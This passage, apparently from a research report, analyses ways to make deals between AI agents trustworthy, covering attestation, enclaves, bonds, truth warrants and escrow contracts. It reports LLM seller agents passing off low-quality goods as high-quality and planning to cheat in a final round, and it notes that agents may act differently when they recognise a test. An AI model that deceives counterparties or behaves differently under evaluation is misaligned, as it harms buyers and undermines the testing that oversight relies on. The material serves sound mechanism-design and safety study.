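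Spot checks take much less computing time than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole computation and then reveals only a sampled path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof.

However, sampling catches only large deviations. Song's design also uses sampling, and at its default settings a provider can skip or falsify just under half the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

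| Method | What the buyer learns | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Stated code ran on this request | The chip maker, and often a cloud provider |
| Full proof | A committed model produced this output | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Spot check | Most of the computation was right | The same, plus the allowed level of error |
| Challenge period | Nobody disproved the result in time | At least one honest checker who reruns the work |

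Xia and colleagues describe the last method, in which a result stands unless someone challenges it before a deadline. This method handles large models with little extra computation, but the buyer has to wait.

### A known model can still cheat

Even a perfect proof of which model and prompt an agent runs doesn't show that the agent will be honest. The model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them how it will behave in a given deal. The prompt is readable, but in the expert-market experiments even a fair-minded prompt didn't remove all the fraud.

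The proof is more useful when combined with testing. In the earlier test protocol, sixty clean purchases cost $6,000 and put an upper bound of 5% on the agent's cheating rate. With attestation, a testing firm could run those trials once and publish the agent's fingerprint beside the result. Each buyer could then check that it was dealing with the same agent. If 10,000 buyers shared the cost, each would pay 60 cents. At a 5% cheating rate, the buyer in the data-cleaning job gains $42.50 on average, so it should take the deal even with no penalty. The fingerprint would also expose a seller that earned good ratings with a careful model and then switched to a cheap one.

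A figure from tests holds only if the agent behaves the same way in live deals, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Its conduct may also depend on things the fingerprint doesn't cover, such as web pages it reads, instructions that arrive later, or a model on someone else's server. A proof that a model produced a clean file doesn't show that the seller sent that file, unless the attested program also handles delivery.

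### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A buyer can get a firmer guarantee by proving what the code around the model can and can't do. That code is short and does the same thing every time. If it can't carry out a harmful action, the model's honesty no longer matters for that action.

Spending limits are the most familiar example. Xia and colleagues describe permission rules that let an agent's account pay only up to a set amount, or only until a set date. The rules also have to cover combinations of permitted payments. With a cap of $100 per payment, an agent that falls for the same trick ten times can still lose its principal $1,000, so the rules need to cap the total too.

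A spending limit mainly protects the agent's own principal. A permission rule can also protect the counterparty if it removes a way for the agent to cheat. For example, a buyer's agent with no power to request refunds can't keep the data it bought and claim the money back, although its principal may still be able to.

Another short program can hold an encrypted file and release the key only when payment arrives. The buyer can't take the data without paying, which removes its $100 gain from cheating. But the program doesn't check whether the file is any good, and a buyer who opens it to check before paying already has the data.

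### Inspecting information without keeping it

This is an old problem in economics. A seller of information has to show it to prove its worth, but once the buyer has seen it, the buyer has no reason to pay. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose moving the inspection into an enclave:

1. The seller's agent and the buyer's agent both run inside the enclave, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
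2. The seller's agent shows the information to the buyer's agent, which judges what it is worth.
3. The two agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
5. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent learned.

Before agreeing to pay in the data-cleaning job, the buyer's agent could count how many of 200 planted errors the seller had fixed. The seller would earn $40 for honest work and nothing for junk, so it would have nothing to gain by cheating. The buyer couldn't keep a copy of a file it rejected.

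The seller has already spent $60 when the bargaining starts, which creates a new risk. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the seller gets (1 + α)/2 of the information's value, where α is the fraction it could earn without this buyer. A file cleaned for one buyer is worth nothing elsewhere, so α is 0 and the seller gets half of $150. That leaves it $15 after costs instead of $40. If the clean data were worth less than $120, the seller would lose money and wouldn't start. For made-to-order work, the two sides should fix the price beforehand and use the enclave only to check whether the file passes.

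The budget protects a buyer whose agent misjudges the price. In one of the paper's examples, information is worth between 0 and 1 and the seller should get 60% of its value. Without a budget, the buyer loses money on average once its agent's errors exceed 0.4. A budget raises that limit to 0.6.

Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret an enclave can safely hold. They suggest splitting it among enclaves run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a chance p of detection, and each colluding provider pays a penalty C when anyone detects one, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

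kC × [1 − (1 − p)^k]/(1 − p)^k

With a $10,000 penalty and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, one provider can safely hold a secret worth $10,000, and a set-up that takes three providers to break can hold one worth $210,000. If the chance of detection is only 10%, three providers can protect a secret worth $11,000. The paper gives no measured detection rates, so its formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting a limit on what a secret can be worth. The formula also assumes that someone can make the providers pay the penalty.

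Agents may not respond sensibly to these protections. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models act for inventors and scored from 0 to 1 how much each revealed to an investor's agent. They told the models about an enclave but did not run one.

| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
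| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

On average, an unsupported claim raised disclosure almost as much as a claim with a passing attestation, so a dishonest investor could get most of the benefit by lying. The effect of a passing attestation also varied widely between models. It more than doubled disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but cut it by about 70% for GPT-4o. All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation. It is safer to have ordinary code check the attestation and block any disclosure until it passes.

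### What the other side gets to see

Showing a prompt can harm the party that shows it. If the buyer's prompt sets a limit of $150, a seller who reads it can ask for $149, and the buyer's gain falls from $50 to $1. A prompt may also contain customer details or trade secrets, and it helps an attacker look for weaknesses. But hiding more can make cooperation harder. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs in a prisoner's dilemma only partial information about each other, and found that the more information the programs had, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

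One compromise is to prove a single property and hide the rest. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the buyer's agent has authority to pay at least $100 without revealing the true limit. Song's design uses a similar idea for hidden prompts. The provider commits to a prompt once and later proves that each reply used it, so customers know the prompt hasn't changed without seeing it.

A buyer who relies on such proofs has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a forklift buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, buys it, and receives an elephant. In the data-cleaning job, a seller could truthfully prove that a file has no missing values after filling the gaps with invented numbers. Proving a property can also reveal a secret. If a drug company proves that it has a safe compound for a certain disease, its rivals learn that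 the search is worthwhile.

Jin and colleagues' design, which puts public code around a private agent, is a practical compromise for the data-cleaning job. The public program could refuse to send any file in which more than ten of the 200 planted errors remain. The buyer would know the rule was in force, and the seller could keep its prompt and methods private. The buyer would have to give the program the list of errors in secret, and the private agent must be unable to read it. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text such as prompts, because code that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the public program.

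## Setting the size of a bond

A public program that blocks any file with too many planted errors can't catch faults its test doesn't cover. To protect the buyer against those faults, the seller can post a bond, which it loses if the buyer shows that the work was junk. The forfeiture is called slashing if a program takes the money under preset rules. A bond doesn't depend on the seller's name, record or future plans, and a cheat that returns under a new identifier has to post another one.

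### The sum for one deal

A bond follows the same rule as any other penalty. If the seller in the data-cleaning job keeps the $100 whatever happens and the buyer can prove junk half the time, the bond must be at least the $60 gain from cheating divided by 0.5, or $120. The program already holds the money, so the bond works even if the seller is a shell company with an empty bank account.

This reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey.

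The bond can be smaller if a cheat who is caught also loses the gain. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, compares this case with one where the cheat keeps the gain, using supply chains in which firms sign claims about goods and stake money on them. If the seller has a 0.5 chance of being caught and would then lose both its $60 gain and the bond, the bond needs to be only 60 × (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or $60. But by the time anyone proves fraud in a supply chain, the counterfeit part is often already in the machine and the payment has cleared. Cochinescu therefore recommends sizing the bond as if the cheat keeps the gain.

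The size of the bond depends heavily on how the buyer checks the work. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, assumes that different checks have different chances of catching work that has the right format but the wrong meaning. The last column of the table applies those chances to the $60 gain.

| Check | Assumed chance of catching subtly wrong work | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
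| Comparing the output's hash | About 0 | No bond is large enough |
| Having several agents do the job and comparing results | 0.33 to 0.67 | $182 to $90 |
| Human review | 0.70 to 0.90 | $86 to $67 |

These chances are assumed, not measured. Adding checkers raises the chance of detection only if they look for different things. Three independent checks that each catch junk 30% of the time will together catch it 66% of the time, but Cochinescu points out that identical checks on identical data all miss the same faults.

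A seller that can't do the work gains the whole $100 from junk, so keeping it out takes a bond of $200.

### When honest sellers lose the bond

If honest sellers also lose the bond 10% of the time, the bond has to rise to $60/(0.5 − 0.1) = $150, and an honest seller's expected margin falls from $40 to $25.

If the checks make too many errors, no bond will work. At an error rate of 20%, the bond has to be $200, and an honest seller expects to lose its entire $40 margin. In general, an honest seller can afford a bond big enough to deter cheating only if it is less than 0.4 times as likely as a cheat to forfeit it. The 0.4 is the honest seller's margin divided by the price, so jobs with thin margins need more accurate checks.

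Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that in standard theory, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence exactly as much as letting off the guilty. Both errors also raise the bond equally, but false accusations leave honest sellers much worse off than missed cheats do. If the buyer's check misses ten percentage points more cheats, or wrongly flags ten percentage points more honest sellers, the $150 bond rises to $200. The honest seller keeps $20 in the first case and nothing in the second.

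*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large a bond can get when the test for cheating is poor. Landowners earn credits for carbon stored in soil, and they can inflate the estimate by drying the soil before a measurement, which makes most of the sensor models read too high. The test wrongly flags 5% of honest landowners and catches a landowner who inflates the estimate by about 11% only 7.7% of the time. That inflation gains the landowner $483, but deterring it takes a bond of $17,785. An honest landowner, who earns $4,269 per round, would expect to lose about $889 of that bond to false alarms. No bond would deter cheating if the test flagged honest and dishonest landowners equally often.

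In this example, a smaller stake is enough to deter a bigger lie. Inflating the estimate by about 57% gains five times as much, but the test catches it 29.4% of the time, so a stake of about $9,900 is enough. The same can happen in the data-cleaning job. A seller that skips a quarter of the work saves $15. If that raises its chance of losing the bond only from 10% to 15%, the bond needed to stop it is $15/0.05, or $300, twice the bond needed to stop a seller from sending complete junk. A bond is therefore better at preventing outright fraud than slightly careless work, unless the buyer has a precise test such as the planted errors.

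### Locked money and shared bonds

Locking up the money costs very little on a single job. At 10% a year, tying up $150 costs about $0.29 for seven days and $3.70 for 90 days, far less than the $15 that an honest seller expects to lose through errors. But every extra dollar of stake makes honest business less profitable, as in Gatta and colleagues' model of stakes and reputation.

The larger problem is having enough money to post the bonds. A seller that starts 20 jobs a day and gets each $150 bond back after a week has 140 jobs open and $21,000 locked up. Sellers of services that cost a few cents also won't want to post a separate bond for every sale. Both kinds of seller have reason to back many deals with one deposit.

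A single $150 bond covering ten open jobs doesn't deter cheating, because a seller that cheats all ten buyers gains $600 and can lose only $150. Each buyer, however, saw a bond that looked big enough. If there were no errors, a larger deposit that the seller forfeits in full as soon as one buyer proves cheating would solve this. It would need to be about $600, half the total of ten separate $120 bonds. But if an honest seller has a 10% chance of a wrongful finding on each job, it has a 65% chance of at least one in ten jobs. The deposit then has to be about $1,726, and an honest seller expects to lose $1,124 of it, far more than the $400 it earns from the ten jobs.

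It works better to reserve $150 of the deposit for each open job and take only that part when a buyer wins a complaint. A seller with ten open jobs then needs $1,500 in total and keeps an average margin of $25 per job, as it would with ten separate bonds. The program holding the deposit has to refuse an eleventh job until one of the reservations ends. Buyers also need to see how much of the deposit is unreserved, as well as the total.

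Blockchain operators have met this problem through restaking, in which they pledge one stake to several services. The more stake two services share, the more profitable attacking both at once becomes, according to *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024). A margin of safety can limit the losses. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) prove in *Robust Restaking Networks* that if every attack costs at least 10% more than it gains, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the total stake can't grow into a loss of more than 1.1%.

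Sellers may also split a bond to reduce the penalty. If a rule took half of any bond under $100 and all of any larger one, a cheat with $150 would lose it all under one identifier but only $75 if it split the money equally among three. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proposes that slashing rules take the same total however many identifiers a party uses.

### Truth warrants in a market of agents

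A truth warrant attaches the bond to one specific claim, such as "at most ten of the 200 planted errors remain", so a challenger doesn't have to prove something as vague as "the work was junk". The seller forfeits the money if a challenger shows that the claim is false.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Sellers couldn't change the prices, but they could advertise a low-quality product as high-quality and charge $8 for it. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller.

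In half of the markets, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a warrant, which put $8 at risk. A buyer paid $1 to challenge a warranted claim and received the $8 if the product was low-quality. The results are averages over five runs of each market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales (low quality sold as high) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
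| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Both sides gained because sellers made more high-quality products. An honest high-quality sale creates $8 of surplus, while an honest low-quality one creates $2.

The payoffs determine how often buyers need to challenge to remove the gain from lying. A seller that lies under a warrant earns $8 − $2 = $6, less the $8 bond if someone challenges it. If buyers challenge at a rate of x, the seller earns 6 − 8x on average, compared with 4 for honest high quality. Lying therefore earns no more than honesty when x is at least 0.25. The study's appendix gives the same threshold, calculated as the $2 saved on production divided by the $8 bond. A successful challenge gains the buyer $7 after the fee, and challenging is worthwhile whenever the buyer puts the chance of a lie above one in eight.

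That threshold treats each product separately, but each seller had only $18 per round for production, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Per dollar spent, a warranted lie earns (6 − 8x)/2 and honest high quality earns 1, so a seller that can sell everything it makes is deterred only if x is at least 0.5. This assumes that bonds don't come out of the same $18, but the appendix is unclear on this.

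Judging by Lei and colleagues' totals, it also seems that no seller ever forfeited a bond. In the warrant markets, sellers made an average of $84 from 14 counterfeit sales, which is exactly the $6 profit per sale that an unpunished lie earns. The buyers' total also matches what they would have gained if nobody had challenged anything. The most likely explanation is that sellers told their remaining lies without warrants, though the accounts may leave out the penalties.

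This makes the fall in counterfeits harder to explain by incentives alone. Everything the sellers listed sold, with or without a warrant, so a seller driven only by payoff would have kept lying and left its products unwarranted. But the sellers had read in their prompts that some products might not sell, and they may have expected buyers to prefer warranted ones. So the experiment is evidence that offering warrants changed what GPT-4o sellers did, but not that forfeiting money taught them to be honest.

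Warrants did little to reduce deception in one of three further tests, in which the researchers posted bad news in the sellers' message channel at the start of each run.

| News to sellers | Counterfeit sales, ratings only | Counterfeit sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants work less well when competition squeezes margins. But the platform still fixed every price, so news of a price war didn't change any seller's margin, and sellers seem to have reacted to the news alone. Counterfeit counts also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 in both price-war markets. Nobody has explained why every ratings-only market with bad news had fewer than ten counterfeits, compared with 45.8 without bad news. Sellers in the bad-news runs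 could exchange messages, which may have affected the counts.

### From repeated markets to single deals

The sellers in TruthMarketTwin traded over ten rounds, remembered earlier results and had ratings to protect, so the fall from 45.8 to 14.0 doesn't measure what warrants would do between strangers who meet once.

A penalty on each claim should still carry over to one-off deals. A seller with $8 at risk loses it in the same round, and a buyer who challenges collects in that round too, so neither has to expect another deal. Lei and colleagues make this argument in their appendix, adding that the threat should be as strong in the last round as in the first. Ratings don't have this property. When the researchers asked sellers in ratings-only markets to imagine that the current round was the last, every one planned to switch to low quality.

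The results over time fit the argument. In the ratings-only markets, sellers' written reasoning shifted towards deception in the last three rounds. In the markets with warrants it did not, and the number of genuine high-quality products held up through the last round. A one-shot market could still produce different results, because sellers and buyers would have no earlier rounds in which to learn how warrants work.

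### Warrants with human buyers

People also seem to value warrants. For *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) ran an online marketplace with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They found that staked claims limited deception. According to Lei and colleagues, whose team includes Mehta, the sellers ran on language models and the buyers were human.

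*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper from the same group, describes an experiment of the same size in more detail. The sellers were seven scripted bots. One always sold good products under warrant, one always cheated, and the others switched between honesty and cheating by fixed rules. The experiment is therefore a better test of how buyers respond than of whether warrants make sellers honest. The draft reports that false claims fell in the warrant market, but notes that this result still needs a statistical test.

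Half of the 250 buyers could see warrants and half could see only ratings. Each buyer played up to seven rounds and could buy up to three of seven products per round. A warrant raised a product's sales by 0.31 units, compared with 0.16 for one step in the seller's net rating. A seller two steps ahead in the ratings would therefore do about as well as one with a warrant, though the draft calls the warrant's effect nearly twice that of reputation. A stranger has no ratings to show, so the more useful result for one-off deals is that products with a warrant made their first sale 3.3 rounds sooner.

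Buyers paid 20% more for warranted products, total sales were 11.4% lower than in the ratings-only market, and buyers ended up worse off overall. The researchers had raised the price of warranted products without giving buyers any more money, which partly explains the losses. Some buyers also lost their fees by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the bond.

The working paper sets a stricter minimum for the bond, (price − cost of the low-quality product)/p, where p is the chance that a cheat loses it. For the data-cleaning job this gives 100/0.5, or $200. A bond of that size keeps out sellers that can't do the work, because cheating loses money instead of merely earning less than honest work. The experiment's bond was below this minimum. A warranted product sold for 12 and a bad one cost 2 to make, so a cheat that lost its bond of 8 still made 2. That is less than the 6 a seller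 that could make good products would earn honestly, but a seller that couldn't make them would still profit from lying.

### Letting a guarantor put up the money

A seller without $150 to spare can ask a guarantor to promise to pay the buyer if the seller cheats. The guarantor then tries to recover the money from the seller. Because the guarantor's own money is at risk, it has a reason to check the seller, so the buyer no longer has to judge a stranger.

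At the earlier chances of 10% and 50%, a guarantor that recovers nothing expects to pay out $15 on an honest job and $75 on a dishonest one. If one in twenty of its sellers cheats, it breaks even with a fee of $18 per job. If one in five cheats, it has to charge $27, which is more than half of an honest seller's margin. A guarantor that is good at spotting cheats can charge less and win the honest sellers' business. It can also spread the cost of testing an agent over thousands of jobs.

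Deterrence depends on what the guarantor can recover from the seller afterwards, because the fee, like a flat insurance premium, doesn't deter cheating by itself. If the guarantor recovers its claim three times in four, it has to claim $200 for each proved case to deter cheating as much as a $150 bond would. It therefore needs to know who the seller is, or hold some of the seller's property.

| | Who ties up money | Who checks the seller | What deters cheating |
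|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | The seller | Nobody, until a dispute | Losing the bond |
| Guarantee | The guarantor | The guarantor | The guarantor's claim on the seller |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover next time |

An insurer usually bears the loss instead of reclaiming it from the seller, so it relies more on choosing its customers carefully. The threat of higher premiums depends on future business, so it doesn't deter a seller planning only one deal. For a single encounter, a guarantee that gives the guarantor a strong claim on the seller is a better substitute for a cash bond than insurance is.

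Guarantors can also run out of money. One with $15,000 in reserve can pay 100 claims of $150, which may be enough if sellers fail independently. But if hundreds of its sellers run on the same model and an update makes that model error-prone, the claims arrive together. The buyer then faces the shared-bond problem again, this time with the guarantor instead of the seller.

### Poor sellers, false claims and falling tokens

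Bonds favour sellers that already have money. A newcomer with $300 can keep two jobs open at a time under $150 bonds. If each bond stays locked for a week, the newcomer can do at most 104 jobs a year, however good its work is. Returning bonds after a day would raise that limit to 730, but would give buyers less time to find faults. A seller with only $100 can't start. A wrongful forfeiture that a large firm could easily absorb could also put a small one out of business.

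*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could post computing resources, such as processor hours or model credits, instead of cash. This would suit a seller that has already bought computing time, but the buyer gets no compensation unless someone can use or resell what the seller forfeits.

A bond also gives buyers a reason to file false complaints. If a false complaint succeeds one time in ten and the buyer receives the whole $150 bond, it earns the buyer $15 on average. Requiring the buyer to post a deposit that it loses if the complaint fails can remove this profit. The deposit has to be at least $16.67, because a buyer who loses it nine times in ten then loses about $15 on average. A buyer who really received junk and has an even chance of proving it still expects to gain about $67 by complaining, provided it can afford the deposit.

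Where anyone may challenge a seller, a cheating seller can challenge itself. If the challenger receives 80% of a forfeited bond, a seller that expects to be caught can complain first under a second identifier, recovering $120 of its $150 bond and losing only $30. Destroying a larger share of the bond prevents this, but leaves less to reward real challengers.

Cochinescu limits wrongful forfeiture by slashing bonds automatically only when the records show who lied, such as when one firm signs two statements that can't both be true. If two firms contradict each other, the system keeps the contradiction as evidence for people to judge. In the data-cleaning job, a seller could lose its bond automatically for signing both "I checked all 10,000 rows" and a log that shows 2,000. A seller that lies consistently would avoid automatic slashing, so this rule protects honest sellers better than buyers.

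A bond can also become too small if it is posted in a currency that loses value. If a seller posts $150 worth of a token that falls 30% during the job, only $105 is at risk. The expected penalty for cheating drops to 0.4 × $105, or $42, and cheating becomes profitable again. A starting bond of $214 would cover such a fall, but an honest seller would then lose more to errors if the price didn't fall. A token pegged to the dollar mostly avoids this problem. A marketplace's own token is a particularly poor choice, because news of widespread cheating would push down its price just when buyers need the bonds.

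Posting a bond from a public blockchain wallet can expose the seller's finances, because anyone can look up the wallet's balance and past payments. A buyer who sees $2 million there may demand a larger bond or a lower price. Competitors can also see from the open bonds how many jobs the seller has and when each began. A new wallet hides little if its money can be traced to the old one. A guarantor can post the bond from its own pooled funds, so buyers and competitors see only the guarantor's wallet. However, the guarantor still learns who the seller is and how much business it does.

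## Holding the payment in escrow

A seller that has taken its $100 in advance and then loses a dispute forfeits its bond but keeps the price. Escrow puts the price at risk too. The buyer still pays before the work starts, but the money goes to a third party or a program:

1. Buyer and seller agree on the job, the price, a deadline and an evaluator, which is the party or program that decides whether the work meets the terms.
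2. The buyer pays $100 into escrow. The seller can check that the money is there before it spends anything on the job.
3. The seller does the work and delivers it.
4. If the evaluator approves the work, the seller receives the $100. If the evaluator rejects it, the buyer gets the $100 back.

### What the seller has to lose

Honest work still earns the seller $40. A cheat collects $100 if nobody proves the cheating, and otherwise collects nothing and loses its bond, B. With a chance q of proof, cheating earns 100(1 − q) − qB on average. Honest work pays at least as well when

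q × (100 + B) ≥ 60

Escrow reduces the required bond by the price, or to zero if the bond would have been smaller than the price. At q = 0.5, the bond falls from $120 to $20, and if q is 0.6 or higher, the seller doesn't need one. A seller that can't do the work gains the full $100 by delivering junk, so keeping it out at q = 0.5 takes a $100 bond instead of a $200 one.

An honest seller still has as much at risk as before. If it faces a 10% chance of a wrongful finding, the condition becomes (0.5 − 0.1)(100 + B) ≥ 60, which requires a $50 bond. A wrongful finding then costs the seller the $50 bond and the $100 price, the same $150 it would have lost from a larger bond without escrow, and its average profit is again $25. The seller also has to cover the $60 cost of the work before it is paid, so each job ties up $110, and a newcomer with $300 can still take on only two jobs at a time.

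### A buyer that denies good work

Escrow gives the buyer a new way to cheat. A buyer that convinces the evaluator that good work was junk gets its $100 back and keeps a file worth $150. If the buyer is also the evaluator, this always works, and the seller is as exposed as if it had delivered before being paid. The seller can also lose its bond. A seller that expects this won't start the job.

It also matters who gets the money if the buyer doesn't respond. A refund would let a dishonest buyer take the file and do nothing, while paying the seller would let a dishonest seller send junk and hope that the buyer's agent crashes or misses the deadline.

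One answer is to put some of the buyer's own money at risk.

### Two deposits for a file with a known hash

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, propose a contract that takes a deposit from each side and needs no third party. It works for a digital file whose hash both sides know in advance. Suppose the seller offers a dataset that is already clean, and an independent tester has published the hash of the version it checked. With deposits of $20, the sale goes as follows:

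1. The seller publishes the price and the hash, and deposits $20.
2. The buyer pays in the $100 price and its own $20 deposit.
3. The seller sends the file, encrypted in a way that lets the buyer prove later what it received.
4. The buyer opens the file, computes its hash, and either accepts it or sends the evidence to the contract.
5. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and both deposits go back. If the buyer complains, the contract computes the hash itself. When the hash is wrong, the buyer gets back its $120 and the seller loses its deposit. When the hash is right, the seller receives the price and the buyer loses its deposit.

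The contract uses a forfeited deposit to pay for the check and destroys the rest, so neither side profits from the other's penalty. If the buyer never responds, the price and both deposits stay locked permanently. The table leaves out the cost of making the file, because the seller already has it.

| Seller sends | Buyer accepts | Buyer complains | Buyer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Buyer +50, seller +100 | Buyer +30, seller +100 | Buyer +30, seller −20 |
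| Wrong file | Buyer −100, seller +100 | Buyer 0, seller −20 | Buyer −120, seller −20 |

The buyer does best by accepting the right file and complaining about the wrong one. The seller can predict this, so it sends the right file and gets $100 rather than sending the wrong one and losing $20. In theory, any deposit above zero is enough.

The argument has a gap if the seller sends data that the buyer can't decrypt. The contract can't determine which side produced the garbage, so a complaint costs both sides their deposits and destroys the payment. The buyer loses $120 by complaining but only $100 by accepting, so a buyer that cares only about money would accept, and the seller would collect $100 for garbage. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's proof assumes that an honest buyer complains anyway.

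They also say their analysis doesn't cover spiteful parties. A buyer that receives the right file and stays silent gives up $20 to leave the seller $120 worse off. With deposits of $100, the same silence would cost the buyer $100 and the seller $200. Larger deposits make spite more expensive, but they exclude traders with little money.

The original data-cleaning job doesn't fit this contract, because nobody knows the hash of the clean file until somebody has cleaned it.

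### A wager for work that a program can't check

For physical goods and services, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) replaces the hash with an arbiter who steps in only when the two sides disagree. The buyer pays the price into the contract and the seller delivers. A dissatisfied buyer can start a dispute by staking a wager. If the seller gives up, the buyer gets back the price and the wager. If the seller stakes the same amount, the arbiter looks at both sides' evidence. The winner receives the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter. The contract treats a buyer that never responds as satisfied, and a seller that ignores a dispute as having given up.

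Suppose the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time and the wager is $100.

- An honest seller facing a false dispute gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60 on average by fighting it, so it fights.
- A cheating seller facing a justified dispute would lose $60 on average by fighting, so it gives up.
- A buyer that disputes good work keeps the $150 file but has an 80% chance of losing the price and its wager. It ends up $10 worse off on average, compared with a gain of $50 from accepting.

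Cheating therefore earns the seller nothing, while honest work earns it $40. If γ is the arbiter's error rate, the wager has to be between 100γ/(1 − γ) and 100(1 − γ)/γ dollars, or between $25 and $400 here. Cheats would gamble on the arbiter making a mistake if the wager were smaller, and honest sellers would be afraid to contest a dispute if it were larger.

The range disappears when the arbiter's error rate, γ, reaches one half, so the arbiter must be right more often than not, and both sides must believe that it is. A seller that thinks the arbiter is wrong 60% of the time will concede a dispute even when it has done good work. With a wager equal to the price, a party deciding whether to start, fight or concede a dispute does at least 100(1 − 2γ) dollars better by choosing honestly, which is $60 at an error rate of 20% but only $10 at 45%. Schwartzbach shows that honesty is still an equilibrium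 when the arbiter decides by coin toss, but then nobody loses anything by lying.

The proof assumes that both sides know whether the seller delivered. In a data-cleaning job, they may honestly disagree about whether the file meets the terms, and the wager then punishes someone who didn't lie. The seller also needs a spare $100 when a dispute begins. A buyer that knows the seller is short of money can dispute good work and win by default. The seller could prevent this by setting the $100 aside beforehand, but that would tie up as much money as a deposit.

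### When one side can bind itself first

These proofs assume that each side makes its choices as the deal unfolds. An agent that can prove which code it runs can instead fix its choices in advance and show them to the other side. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study parties that can bind themselves irrevocably and make their commitments depend on each other's. They find that a seller can use this power to attack the dual-deposit contract:

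1. The seller deploys a program that sends the right file only if the buyer has bound itself to complain about it. Otherwise the program sends a wrong file.
2. If the buyer refuses, it receives the wrong file, complains, and ends up with 0.
3. If the buyer agrees, it receives the right file, makes the false complaint and loses its $20 deposit. It ends up with $30.

The buyer does better by agreeing, so it makes a complaint that both sides know is false. The seller receives $100, the same as in an honest sale, so under the contract's rules only a spiteful seller would make the threat. But a seller might demand $15 outside the contract to drop the threat, and the buyer would do better to pay than to lose its deposit.

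The attack works only if the seller commits first and the buyer can commit afterwards. If the buyer commits first, or only one side can commit, the honest outcome still holds.

Raising the buyer's deposit above the $50 it gains from the deal stops this version of the attack, because the buyer would then be worse off agreeing than refusing. But a seller can threaten to send garbage instead. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's model, a buyer that receives garbage always loses both the price and its deposit. Landis and Schwartzbach find that no deposit is large enough to defeat that threat.

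Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the wager contract does resist such attacks. Forcing a false dispute there would send the seller to an arbiter who sometimes rules wrongly. In the earlier example, this would cut the seller's average receipts from $100 to $60, so the seller has no reason to force a dispute. Switching to the wager contract is one known fix, but it requires a good arbiter. They leave general methods for designing resistant contracts to future work. If a contract is between two parties who can see each other's moves, a fast algorithm can at least check for the weakness before anyone uses the contract.

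### One evaluator and a deadline

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 25 February 2026), the draft standard for escrow between agents, is simpler than either of these contracts. It calls the buyer the client and the seller the provider. The client chooses an evaluator and a deadline when it creates the job, and can't change the evaluator later.

| Stage | Who can act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client | Pays the agreed price into escrow, or cancels |
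| Funded | The provider | Submits a reference to the work, such as its hash |
| Funded | The evaluator | Can reject the job, which refunds the client |
| Submitted | Only the evaluator | Approves, which pays the provider, or rejects, which refunds the client |
| Past the deadline, with no decision | Anyone | Can trigger a full refund to the client |

The evaluator can be a third party, another program or the client itself. A client that evaluates its own job can reject good work and still keep the file. With a separate evaluator, the client can't withdraw the money before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work. But if the evaluator never responds, the client gets a refund, which is the opposite of Schwartzbach's rule. An inactive evaluator therefore hurts the provider as much as a hostile one.

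The standard has no deposits and no appeals. *SoK* notes that this kind of escrow shifts the need for trust onto the evaluator, which a provider might bribe. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion forum points out that a contract can check that the evaluator and the provider have different addresses, but not that different people control them.

The reference code that Crapis and colleagues published with the draft can pay the evaluator a share of the price, but only if the evaluator approves the work, so an evaluator that depends on these fees for income has a reason to approve bad work. The code also omits the draft's requirement that the client state the price it expects when it pays, so the provider can raise the price just before the payment goes through, up to the amount the client has authorised the contract to take. A buyer's agent using this code should authorise only the exact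 price.

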